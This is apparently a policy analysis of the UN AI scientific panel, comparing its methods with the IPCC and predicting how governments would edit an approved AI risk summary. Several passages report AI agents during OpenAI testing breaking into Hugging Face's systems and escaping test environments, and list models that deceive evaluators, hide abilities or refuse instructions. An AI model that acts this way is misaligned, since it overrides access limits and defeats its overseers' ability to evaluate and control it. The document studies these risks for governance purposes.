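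The members divided the subject among seven working groups, on topics ranging from the science of AI to child safety. Members ranked the groups by how much they thought they could contribute to each. Everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, and the whole panel met online every week. Most members attended two or three meetings a week. After meeting in Madrid in April, the members formed a small editorial group of volunteers to make urgent decisions.

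The other co-chair, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, told the Assembly that differences between nations had not been the hardest part. But because 40 people had to agree, and the contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, she said governments would be reading "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Some of the caution that critics blame on governments at the IPCC would probably exist without them, since any large group that has to agree on a text tends to settle on its less controversial claims.

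However, the panel's rule was looser than the IPCC's. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), its preliminary report represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. One member who keeps objecting therefore should not be able to hold up the whole text.

Governments asked questions at the briefing, 12 days before publication. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, asked whether the report would include concrete recommendations and how the panel would approach technology transfer. The EU asked for the main conclusions so far, which suggests it had not seen a draft. It also proposed subjects for future briefs and asked how the report would show scientific disagreements. These exchanges could influence what the panel writes about next, but they came too late to affect much of the July text.

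### What the UN AI Panel published in 2026

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its central warning is that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. Policymakers also face what it calls an evidence dilemma, because by the time the evidence for a decision exists, it may be too late to act. Bengio leads both the panel and the International AI Safety Report, which uses the same term for the same problem. Two of that report's senior advisers and India's nominee to its advisory panel are also members of the UN AI Panel. Agreement between the two assessments is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between separate groups would be.

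The preliminary report's executive summary also names countries, attributing 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers to the United States and 15 percent to China. In Berlin in 2014, governments could not agree on a sentence about the ten largest emitters, although it named none of them.

In September, the panel published its first thematic brief, on a breach that occurred while OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News story, dates the breach to between May and July.

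The brief's title names both companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), gives the main findings. The immediate lesson is that someone overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel is more worried about how developers train agents, because today's methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they are doing. It also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, a subject close to the limits of the panel's mandate, which excludes military uses.

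A brief on capacity-building (what countries need in order to benefit from AI) followed in November. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found that countries do not have to develop the most advanced models themselves, and that simpler systems built for specific tasks have already helped in health and agriculture. It also found that AI often performs much worse in underrepresented languages, and that users can bypass its safety protections more easily in some of them.

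At the June briefing, the Group of 77 and China had asked for capacity-building to be a priority. The panel may have been planning the brief anyway. But if governments did influence the choice of topic, they had no say in the wording, which seems a reasonable division of work.

### The design options of 2024

The UN could have given governments a much larger role. In July 2024, before the UN had decided what kind of panel to create, the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on the options. Pouget and colleagues drew on the workshop for a paper arguing that no single assessment can do everything governments want. For example, a report that covers every country's concerns will be slow and less focused, and one that relies on peer-reviewed research will miss what companies know about their latest systems.

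They therefore recommended two assessments. The UN should produce broad reports every few years, with governments closely involved, as they are at the IPCC. A separate group of independent scientists should report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI, and governments should do little more than endorse the questions it addresses.

The paper compares three existing models for the UN's part:

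| Model | What governments do | Main drawback, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Approve the summary line by line | Usually takes five to seven years |
| IPBES, which assesses biodiversity | Decide the scope and approve summaries in less detail | Less consistent and less relevant to policy |
| UNSCEAR, which assesses radiation | Provide data and review drafts without approving them | Suited to a stable field with few countries involved |

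The main argument for copying the IPCC is that governments are more likely to act on findings they helped to write. Pouget and colleagues also think the negotiation itself is valuable, because the officials who take part get to know each other and meet again in other talks. They add that a broad report would interest countries that care more about sharing in AI's benefits than about its risks, such as China, France and many poorer countries.

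But Pouget and colleagues warn that political interests can dilute the findings, especially when authors estimate how likely future scenarios are. They cite an accusation that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. The record since 2007 supports the general warning better than this accusation, since governments mostly removed text or made it vaguer. What happened to "very high confidence" in Brussels could also happen to an estimate of AI risk. Pouget and colleagues also concede that later bodies modelled on the IPCC have been less successful, and that the IPCC itself has struggled with growing politicization.

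Three possible hosts were considered for the independent report. The network of national AI safety institutes had technical knowledge but few member countries. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, had long experience producing yearly reports but could not easily include China as an equal. The International Science Council had a more global membership but less secure funding. No host has yet taken over from the UK.

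The UN did not follow their main recommendation and instead created a panel of independent scientists, which they had advised against because it could "dilute the content on AI risks" without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The panel's first year only partly confirms the fear of dilution. The July report had to cover agriculture, education and culture as well as the dangers of advanced AI, but the September brief dealt only with those dangers and was blunt. Their objection about legitimacy is harder to answer, because no government has to stand by anything the panel writes.

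The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise in which an Advisory Council could amend the wording of the UN's report if two thirds of the council's members agreed. The council would also approve the final report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority.

This would have shifted the burden of persuasion to governments that wanted to remove text. If the 107 governments in Berlin in 2014 had voted under such a rule, deleting the income groups would have taken 72 votes. There were about fifteen known objectors, so the charts would probably have survived. However, any 36 governments could have blocked the whole summary, and those outvoted on the charts would have had little reason to feel bound by the result. The proposal would protect the text better than consensus does, but it would somewhat weaken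 the governments' commitment to the result, which is what makes approval worthwhile.

### Years, months and weeks

The IPCC completed its six assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023. The gaps between them grew from five years to nine and averaged 6.6. The two editions of the International AI Safety Report came out 13 months apart, with two updates in between. The UN AI Panel published its preliminary report 17 weeks after its first meeting. Its September brief came out seven to twelve weeks after the breach ended, depending on when in July that was. The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page.

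AI reports need to be written faster because their subject changes faster. The preliminary report cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The table shows how far a report would lag if it described the systems available when work on it began. The last row uses the 34 months between the invitation to write the IPCC's 1.5°C report and its approval.

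| Time from start to publication | Growth if length doubles every 7 months | Growth if length doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 34 months | 29 times | 362 times |

The trend may not continue, and authors can update their text while they work. Software tasks are only one measure of what AI can do. But even at the slower rate, a report that took as long as the 1.5°C report could be badly out of date by the time it was published. Climate findings go out of date more slowly. The statement that humans very likely caused most of the recent warming was still useful to governments six years after they approved it.

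Approval is only a small part of why IPCC reports take so long. The session that approved Working Group III's summary in 2022 lasted two weeks. Far more time goes into agreeing on the outline, recruiting volunteers, and writing and reviewing thousands of pages. Governments could therefore conceivably approve a short AI summary every year. Briefs like the one in September would be much harder to approve, because ministries would need time to read the draft and consult each other before sending a delegation.

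Speed also has drawbacks for the AI assessments. Bengio told the General Assembly that the preliminary report could not be comprehensive in the time available. The panel released the September brief in an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The International AI Safety Report uses sources that have not been peer reviewed, because researchers often publish important results elsewhere first. An IPCC report goes through several rounds of review, which take longer but give more chances to catch mistakes.

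### Uncertainty without a common scale

The IPCC gives its authors defined terms for likelihood and confidence. The rules for the first International AI Safety Report are less formal, requiring authors to state where experts agree, explain where and why they disagree, and acknowledge the limits of the evidence. Resolution 79/325 does not prescribe a scale for likelihood or confidence for the UN AI Panel either.

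Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 edition that progress in AI until 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. These outcomes cover nearly every possibility, and the sentence does not rank them. They also write that adoption of AI "likely" remains below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In an IPCC summary, "likely" would mean a probability of at least 66 percent, but here the reader has to guess what probability is meant. To be more specific about the future, the team added scenarios and forecasts based on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events.

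The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". "May" could mean a 1 percent chance or a 60 percent chance. IPCC authors would probably not have given a probability either, since likelihood terms suit only well-defined outcomes and "catastrophic outcomes" is hard to define. But they could have graded the evidence and the agreement among experts, which would have told readers whether the claim rests on many studies or on a few people's judgement.

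The panel sometimes conveys this in plain words. For instance, it cites "one study" for the doubling of task lengths, which cautions readers about as well as "limited evidence" would. It then forecasts that if the trend continues, agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. This conditional forecast is honest, but the panel doesn't say how likely the trend is to continue, which a policymaker would most want to know.

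A scale could show how far some members' concern rises above the floor that Ressa mentioned. Suppose the members' estimates of the chance of some disaster range from 5 to 50 percent. All 40 could accept a sentence stating that the disaster "could happen", or that its probability is at least 5 percent. A government reading either version would not learn that some members consider the disaster as likely as not. Under the IPCC's guidance, authors could instead report the range, or state that agreement is low.

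A scale would not remove the disagreement, and a number nobody can justify would be worse than "may". The September brief handles this problem carefully by separating what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that humans will stay in control.

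## What the record predicts for an AI risk summary that governments approve

Governments have never approved an AI assessment line by line, so a forecast has to combine the IPCC's record with what governments want on AI. If the UN AI Panel had to bring a short summary to a plenary under the IPCC's rules, with its members acting as the authors, China's requests would be fairly predictable from what it has published about AI. The American position is less clear, since the United States voted against appointing the panel's members and might not attend.

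### China's official positions on AI

The most detailed official Chinese text on AI risk is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and AI. According to the preface, AI is beginning to improve itself, and people need to watch whether it develops beyond what they can foresee and control. The framework lists risks such as models that deceive their testers, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. It also calls for shared principles on catastrophic risks.

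The 2025 version had already covered the danger that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) argues that the framework's main audience was Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers, although it came with an official English translation. If so, the framework is better evidence of what Chinese officials believe than a speech to foreign diplomats would be. But it is non-binding guidance, and Chinese delegates at an approval session would also consider how other governments could use a sentence against China.

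Chinese institutions differ more on how urgent the risk of losing control of AI is. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, gave it medium-low priority in November 2025. CAICT considered the potential harm very high but the near-term likelihood low. The same month, a report for the World Internet Conference, which the internet regulator organizes, warned of risks to international security "and even human survival". It proposed international emergency procedures that could include halting a model's deployment. Yi Zeng, China's nominee to the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, co-led this work.

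The foreign ministry talks more about who should govern AI and who should have access to it. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), a spokesperson calls for stronger safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control and describes the UN as the main channel for governing it. In December 2026 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the peaceful use of technology for the fourth time. The spokesperson welcomed the adoption and condemned the abuse of export controls and a technological "iron curtain", according to Sputnik's *中国外交部：滥用出口管制、构筑“科技铁幕”不得人心* (2026).

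TC260 classifies export controls by "certain countries" as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. A Chinese delegate could therefore argue that a summary of AI risks is incomplete if it leaves out export controls.

### A sentence on losing control

The two negotiations below are invented, and no delegate has made any of the requests in them. In both, governments behave as they have at the IPCC and follow their stated positions or obvious interests on AI.

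In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as the agents gain more freedom to act. It adds that current oversight mechanisms are "unable to adequately manage this", mainly because evaluators have no reliable way to detect a model that hides its abilities or intentions. The panel gives no confidence level, so this example assumes that it assigns high confidence to both statements in the summary.

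| Words in the draft | Who would object | Reason they would give | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "losing control" | United States, others | The term could mean one ignored instruction or a permanent loss | A footnote with a definition |
| "grows significantly" | China, United States | The report has no figure for the increase | "can increase" |
| "unable to adequately manage" | United States | Safeguards differ between developers | "have limitations" |
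| "high confidence" in the growing risk | China | Much of the evidence comes from laboratory tests | Kept, for the weaker claim |
| No mention of developing countries | Group of 77 and China | Most countries cannot test leading models | Added |

The request for a definition would probably improve the text, as the glossary entry for "evidence" did in Bangkok. The dispute over "high confidence" would be harder to settle. China could cite CAICT's view that a loss of control is unlikely in the near term. The authors could answer that their sentence is about how the risk changes as agents become more autonomous, and that this change can be clear even if the risk is still small. A compromise would resemble the one on transport in 2022, when the authors weakened a claim by adding "can" and gave it high confidence.

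China might also want the sentence to appear after more familiar risks. CAICT gave data leaks by chatbots a higher priority than loss of control, because leaks are much more likely. But suppose a leak has a 90 percent chance and would do 1 unit of harm, while a loss of control has a 1 percent chance and would do 1,000 units. The expected harm is then 0.9 units for the leak and 10 for the loss of control, which would put loss of control first. The order depends on numbers nobody can estimate well, so the authors could defend their own order but could not prove China's wrong.

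The approved text might read:

> As AI agents become more autonomous, the risk that humans lose control of them can increase (high confidence). Existing oversight mechanisms have limitations in addressing this risk, and many developing countries lack the capacity to assess it (high confidence).

The edited summary still mentions the risk, and the addition about developing countries is accurate. But almost every safeguard has limitations, so a minister would not learn from this wording that the panel considers the present ones inadequate. The authors would find the change hard to resist because the new wording is true. IPCC authors had the same problem with "positively correlated" in Stockholm, but the carbon budget depended on their original wording, while no calculation depends on the word "unable" here.

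### A sentence that names two companies

The panel's September brief names OpenAI and Hugging Face. A summary sentence based on it might read:

> AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Poor cybersecurity contributed to the breach, but current training methods can also produce agents that deliberately break safety rules.

The United States would have the most obvious reason to remove "OpenAI". Its delegates could not argue that they wanted to protect an American company, but they could argue that naming one developer is selective when there have been several incidents. China made a similar argument about the choice of years in its comments on the Berlin draft. The point would be fair here too, and the fair remedy would be to name the other developers. But IPCC delegates have often met such objections by deleting the comparison, because adding to it would have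 created more opponents.

TC260's framework suggests that China would not insist on naming an American company. One of its boxes describes models that broke out of their test environments and entered real outside systems, and it attributes this to "individual models" without naming a developer or a country. The Chinese authorities could have named American companies there without asking anyone's permission.

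China also has its own AI companies to protect. Its commerce ministry objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI companies in October 2026, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). If governments approved a sentence naming OpenAI, it would set a precedent for naming a Chinese developer after the next incident, and Washington could cite that sentence to justify more sanctions.

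A footnote recording the American objection might keep the name in the summary if only the United States objected, but probably not if China and other countries with AI companies did too.

Other words would cause trouble too. "Broke into" suggests a crime, and a delegate could propose "gained unauthorized access to". "Poor cybersecurity" raises the question of whose it was, so the approved version would avoid an answer. Some delegates would object to "deliberately" because it implies that software has intentions. China would have little reason to join them, since TC260 itself describes models that actively deceive their evaluators. The result might be:

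> Some AI agents have gained unauthorized access to external systems during testing. Cybersecurity weaknesses contributed to this, and some training methods can produce agents that do not follow safety rules.

This keeps the attribution (that agents entered outside systems, and why) but removes the responsibility. Readers would still learn that the danger is real, but a regulator would have to look in the underlying report to find out which developer to question.

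Vague wording of this kind can appear without a negotiation. The UK Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a parliamentary report, mentions agents that broke out of test environments and accessed government systems, but names no developer. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not name the social media platform in a disputed case of election interference, but it did name Anthropic when it described what the company's Mythos model could do. Measuring the effect of approval would therefore require comparing the approved summary with the authors' draft, not with an ideal text.

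### Five predictions

The table extends the two examples to the subjects that governments would probably contest. Each prediction assumes that governments approve the assessment and that both China and the United States take part in the approval.

| Prediction | Climate precedent | AI counterpart | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments keep the main risks but weaken the wording about certainty or severity | They kept "very likely" in Paris but removed "very high confidence" in Brussels | Loss of control and weapons misuse | They delete one of these risks, or approve the draft's wording on both unchanged |
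| Findings about harm name no country or company | The Bangkok footnote on past emissions named no countries | Incidents involving AI agents | The approved summary names the developer in an incident |
| Governments delete comparisons of national capability or merge the countries into larger groups | They deleted the income groups in Berlin | Shares of computing power and leading models | The summary gives separate figures for the United States and China |
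| Capacity building gets in, but blame for unequal access stays out | Finance and technology became a "critical enabler" in Incheon, but China's sentence on barriers to technology transfer failed in Interlaken | Training, computing power and chip export controls | The summary omits capacity building or blames export controls |
| Verdicts on particular policies become neutral lists of advantages and drawbacks | Governments deleted the past effects of policies from an outline in Hangzhou | Limits on open models or chip sales | The summary states that such a limit does or does not reduce risk |

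A comparison of national capability would raise the same problem as the income groups did in Berlin. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. The United States has 75 percent of computing power, China has 15 percent, and all other countries together have 10 percent.

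If the summary grouped the two leaders together, they would have 90 percent of this computing power and the rest of the world 10 percent. If it instead divided countries into "developed" and "developing" and counted China as developing, the developing group would have 15 to 25 percent, depending on how much of the remaining 10 percent developing countries own. Without China, the group would have at most 10 percent. China's classification affects the group's share of models even more. The group would account for 35 to 48 of the 107 models (33 to 45 percent) with China, but at most 13 (12 percent) without it.

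The climate treaty's two groups made China's emissions growth hard to see. Dividing countries into developed and developing in an AI summary would obscure how little AI capability most developing countries have. China presents itself as a developing country and would probably still prefer this division. A group consisting of China and the United States would suggest that both owe other countries something.

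China would also have a reason to keep the American figure. Its science minister called technological monopolies a major challenge at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), and an American share of 75 percent of the computing power supports that complaint. The same complaint would give the United States a reason to remove the figure. Because China might defend the comparison even though it makes neither country look good, this prediction is less certain than the one about company names.

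China would have an easier case for capacity building than it had for technology transfer in Interlaken. According to Concordia AI, Premier Li Qiang has called for AI to be an international public good and promised support for capacity building in the Global South. The Group of 77 asked the panel to prioritize capacity building. The underlying report also contains ample support, since it finds that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The United States could hardly claim that the evidence is missing, though it could oppose a sentence about who should pay.

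The preliminary report mentions the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support", which is close to China's complaint about export controls, though it does not accuse any country of using that power. China could cite the phrase to support a sentence on barriers to access. The United States would answer that the panel had not assessed whether export controls cause unequal access, and that other causes, such as a lack of electricity and skills, matter too. That argument would be enough to block the sentence, as a similar one was in Interlaken.

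### Open models and the choice of institutions

A table in the panel's preliminary report compares open-weight models, which anybody can download and modify, with proprietary models, which stay under the developer's control. It rates the developer's ability to prevent misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models and "maximum but currently insufficient" for proprietary ones. A reader could easily infer that governments should restrict the release of the most capable open-weight models.

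Chinese developers publish some of the leading open-weight models, so China would probably object to the table. It could not deny the danger, because TC260 acknowledges that users can remove or bypass an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. But TC260 also says that closed models' safety rules are opaque, hard for outsiders to audit and impossible for users to adjust. China could ask for the summary to cover the drawbacks of both kinds of model, and the panel itself wrote that they create "different trade-offs". The delegates would probably approve that phrase and drop the table.

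Both lists of drawbacks are accurate, but they concern different problems. The difficulty outsiders have in auditing a closed model is a reason to demand access for auditors, but it doesn't make an open model without safeguards any less dangerous. A summary that only listed the advantages and drawbacks of each kind of model would omit the comparison that a government worried about misuse needs.

Chip sales would divide the two countries the other way. China would welcome a finding that export controls do not make AI safer, and the United States would welcome a finding that they do. Each could object that the other's sentence was policy prescriptive. The summary would therefore probably omit the question, even if the underlying report had good evidence on it.

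Governments would also argue over how to describe institutions, much as they argued in Berlin over whether to call the UNFCCC the "central" or "primary" forum. The panel calls a UN platform for dialogue "one promising option". China would want "main channel", the phrase its foreign ministry uses. It might also ask for the summary to mention the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it promotes and which TC260 describes as authoritative and open.

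The United States would probably resist both. Xinhua's *Китай выступает против блокового противостояния в сфере ИИ* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an American plan to tell partner countries not to join rival AI initiatives, and the spokesperson rejected bloc confrontation. This is weak evidence of American policy, because it is a Chinese state agency's account of a question about a reported letter, but it is consistent with the American vote against the panel's members.

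### How far the comparison with climate holds

China disputed the main climate finding in 2007, but its official documents already accept the comparable findings about AI, that people could lose control of AI systems and that criminals or terrorists could use them to make weapons. A Chinese delegate who denied that either risk exists would have to contradict TC260. The main risks will therefore probably stay in the summary, in weaker wording. This is one of the safest predictions, with odds of perhaps four in five, though all the odds in this section are rough judgements.

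The documents could go out of date quickly, though. CAICT called a loss of control unlikely in the near term, and ten months later TC260 described models entering real outside systems. If incidents become more serious, China may want stronger language, which would be welcome but would make the prediction wrong. In the climate negotiations, the evidence took years to change what governments would accept.

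The United States may object more often than China does, because most of the companies with the leading models are American and findings about their failures would affect it most. In many climate disputes, one of the two countries defended the sentence that the other disliked. But both would want company names deleted, so governments without large AI companies would have to defend keeping them. The two countries could also settle such questions beforehand through the bilateral AI dialogue they set up in September 2026. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) quotes a Chinese spokesperson describing the dialogue as part of a stable relationship, while insisting on the UN's central role.

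The strongest prediction is therefore that the summary will name no companies, with a probability of perhaps nine in ten. This depends heavily on the United States attending, because a government that stays away cannot withhold its consent, as the United States could not in Hangzhou in 2025. Without the United States, an American company's name would stay in unless China or another government objected, and the chance of a summary with no company names might be closer to even. If the name did stay in, the approval would be less valuable, because the company's own government would not have agreed to it.

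No AI treaty exists under which states could cite a summary against each other, as they do with IPCC summaries under the UNFCCC. This should make the first sessions easier, but the fight over the IPCC's 1990 synthesis suggests that the prospect of negotiations can be enough to start a dispute. Even without a treaty, a government could cite the summary's findings to justify sanctions or export controls, and people harmed by an AI system could cite them in court, as climate campaigners have done with IPCC summaries.

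The lack of a treaty is the strongest reason to doubt the prediction about national capability. The income groups mattered in Berlin because they could have determined who had to cut emissions, but no country has a comparable obligation to share computing power. The panel has also already published the American and Chinese shares, apparently without much trouble. There is perhaps a three in five chance that governments would delete or merge the figures, and it would rise if talks began on sharing the benefits of AI or limiting its development.

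Access to evidence is a bigger problem for AI than for climate. Climate scientists mostly rely on published studies, which any delegation can check. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that government experts mainly receive the test results developers choose to share, so confidence in safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". If the scientists drafting the summary cannot publish a company's test results, they cannot use them to defend a sentence in the plenary. A delegate from a country with a leading developer or its own testing institute could claim to have seen contrary evidence, and nobody else in the room could check that claim.

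China's appeal to its own scientists in Brussels should have failed because their opinion was not in the underlying report. For AI, the report may often lack the most relevant evidence, which would make appeals to outside evidence harder to dismiss. This is another reason to expect governments to weaken the wording on certainty. The United States would benefit at least as much as China, because it has more companies with relevant data.

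The panel's mandate excludes military uses, which removes what would probably be the hardest subject but also gives delegates a new way to object. The panel concluded that some risks from chemical and biological technologies fall outside its mandate because they concern the military. A delegate could say the same about cyberattacks, or about chips that both armies and companies use. Saudi Arabia's similar objection in Incheon failed, but an objection under the panel's mandate would have a better chance because the exclusion is much more explicit.

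China has also raised some AI risks itself. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, its government called for keeping weapon systems under human control and warned of growing risks from combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, according to AI Safety in China. China might therefore accept a sentence on chemical weapons that another government wanted to exclude.

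Some AI findings have little precedent in the climate record because they concern political systems. The preliminary report warns that the concentration of AI "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". It also cites a study of 37 countries in which language models rated those with tighter media control more favourably. China would very likely oppose both statements, and other governments that control their media would share the objection. China's recent diplomacy stresses equal sovereignty over AI, as *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026) reports.

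The closest climate case is China's objection in Hangzhou to a reference to social unrest and conflict. That case is a weak basis for a forecast, but the incentives are clear. The summary could also do without these statements, since they are only a small part of a report on AI. Governments would probably delete them or reduce them to a sentence about the importance of reliable information.

The prediction on capacity building is fairly strong because developing countries want capacity building with or without a treaty. There is perhaps a four in five chance that the summary will include it and leave out blame for export controls. The prediction of neutral wording on policies is somewhat weaker, at perhaps seven in ten. Its main precedent is from an outline rather than a summary, and governments could still approve a narrow finding about a policy that neither China nor the United States uses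 or opposes. Limits on open models or chip sales would not meet that condition.

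## Whether leaving governments out avoids the dispute or postpones it

The argument for keeping governments out of an AI assessment is that a government that does not have to approve the report cannot delete anything from it, so the findings come out intact and on time. The counterargument is that this only postpones the dispute, which moves to the mandate, the choice of members, the funding and what governments do with the finished report. Both could be right. Moving the dispute may still help if arguing over who sits on a panel does less harm than arguing over what its report says.

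### The negotiation of the mandate

Before the UN AI Panel was created, governments argued about how much influence they should have over it. Developing countries wanted some say in how the panel runs and, according to Oweke, a larger role in nominating its experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

Richer countries had less to lose from an independent panel. Hughes finds that the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom supplied 34 percent of the authors who drafted the IPCC's summaries in the last two assessments. She describes approval as the stage where developing countries can contest how northern scientists have framed the subject. An assessment without governments removes that opportunity. The UN AI Panel partly makes up for this by drawing its members from a wide range of countries.

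Governments agreed more easily that technology companies should have no undue influence on the panel. They also wanted to limit the UN's role to logistics. According to Oweke, UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and some lobby governments or interpret the rules to suit themselves.

When the General Assembly adopted the resolution in August 2025, the United States let it pass without a vote. At the same meeting, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United States demanded a vote on a different text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and was the only country to oppose it. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but still insisted on capacity building.

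China's own role is hard to determine because the published statement comes from the whole bloc. According to Concordia AI, a plan released a month earlier at the World AI Conference in Shanghai had called for the panel's early launch, so China at least seems to have wanted the panel to exist.

Governments excluded military uses from the panel's mandate without having to edit a single sentence, which counts against the claim that leaving governments out protects the findings. The exclusion also settled the question in advance rather than just postponing it.

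### The vote on the members

In February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on the panel's members, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against them. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* gives the result as 117 to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

The American delegate expressed "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted" and called it an overreach of the UN's mandate. She said the UN should stick to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel cannot regulate anything, so she was objecting to what other governments might later do with its findings.

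Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, who it said helped manage a leading Russian state bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject one name and abstained instead. Voting on the whole list protects a panel from governments that want to remove an inconvenient scientist, but it would also let a bad appointment through.

China urged the panel to make capacity building a "core issue". The UK asked the members to agree among themselves how to write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules. Both countries were trying to influence the panel, but neither could force it to act, and the vote changed no appointments.

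### How governments received the AI reports

Governments come closest to officially backing the International AI Safety Report when they nominate an adviser. In February 2026, China still had a nominee for the second edition, but the United States, which had one in July 2025, did not. That same February, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to an AFP story on SpaceDaily.

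The American withdrawal did not stop the second edition, and American companies still commented on the draft. But the US government can now say it had no part in the findings. Nominating an adviser is a weak form of backing, because a government gives up almost nothing by doing it. China signed the joint statement at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, shortly after the first edition appeared. The United States and the UK did not, although the UK had commissioned the report.

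The UN AI Panel presented its preliminary report at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, to more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The Chinese news site Guancha, drawing on reporting by the Christian Science Monitor, wrote that month that China had a high-level presence, while the US Commerce Department sent one official of assistant-secretary rank. Linda Bonyo, who founded an African legal organization, said that organizers used to hold online meetings in the afternoon, East African time, so that Americans could attend, but now hold them in the morning for the Chinese. Guancha had an obvious reason to like this story, but the low-ranking American delegation fits the February vote.

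With no text to negotiate, governments in Geneva talked mostly about their own priorities. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article by three legal scholars on EJIL:Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, compares their statements. The Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to human rights law. Uruguay had spoken for the group in February and June, yet its own statement mentioned human rights law and the group's did not, probably because the group can only include what all its members accept. Consensus can therefore narrow what governments say about a report even when they cannot change its text.

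The scholars found that the Dialogue might produce commitments on one subject, universal access to AI, which China and most developing countries had wanted to discuss before there was any report. The panel's main warning, that safeguards are not keeping up, did not lead to a comparable plan. In the short run, ignoring a finding has much the same effect as deleting it, but an ignored finding stays in the report and can still be cited when an incident makes it relevant.

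A member of the panel can also speak in a way that suits a government. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Haitao Song, one of the two Chinese members, told the meeting that developing countries lack the capacity to evaluate AI systems and that China was systematically helping them build it through the UN. The first point is a finding of the panel, and the second is praise for his own government's policy. Xinhua may have picked the remarks it liked best, and members from other countries may have spoken in a similar way, but a listener could easily have taken both points as the panel's view.

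The September brief on OpenAI's agents had a more direct reception. Days after the panel published it, France convened the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of advanced AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from a New York University research centre, reports that Kratsios warned against letting dialogue "drift toward global governance", while China took the opposite position. Neither government had been able to remove OpenAI's name from the brief. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, addressed the meeting and asked for a fast system for reporting AI incidents.

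This is the best case so far for leaving governments out, because the panel named the company within weeks and the subject reached the Security Council. But the brief may not have prompted the meeting. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health database, which gave governments another reason to worry.

| Occasion | China | United States |
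|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, list of July 2025 | Had a nominee | Had a nominee |
| Mandate of the UN AI Panel, August 2025 | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Had a nominee | Had no nominee |
| Vote on the panel's members, February 2026 | In favour | Requested the vote and opposed the list |
| Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Sent senior officials | Sent one Commerce Department official |
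| Security Council, September 2026 | Took the opposite position to the United States | Warned against global governance |

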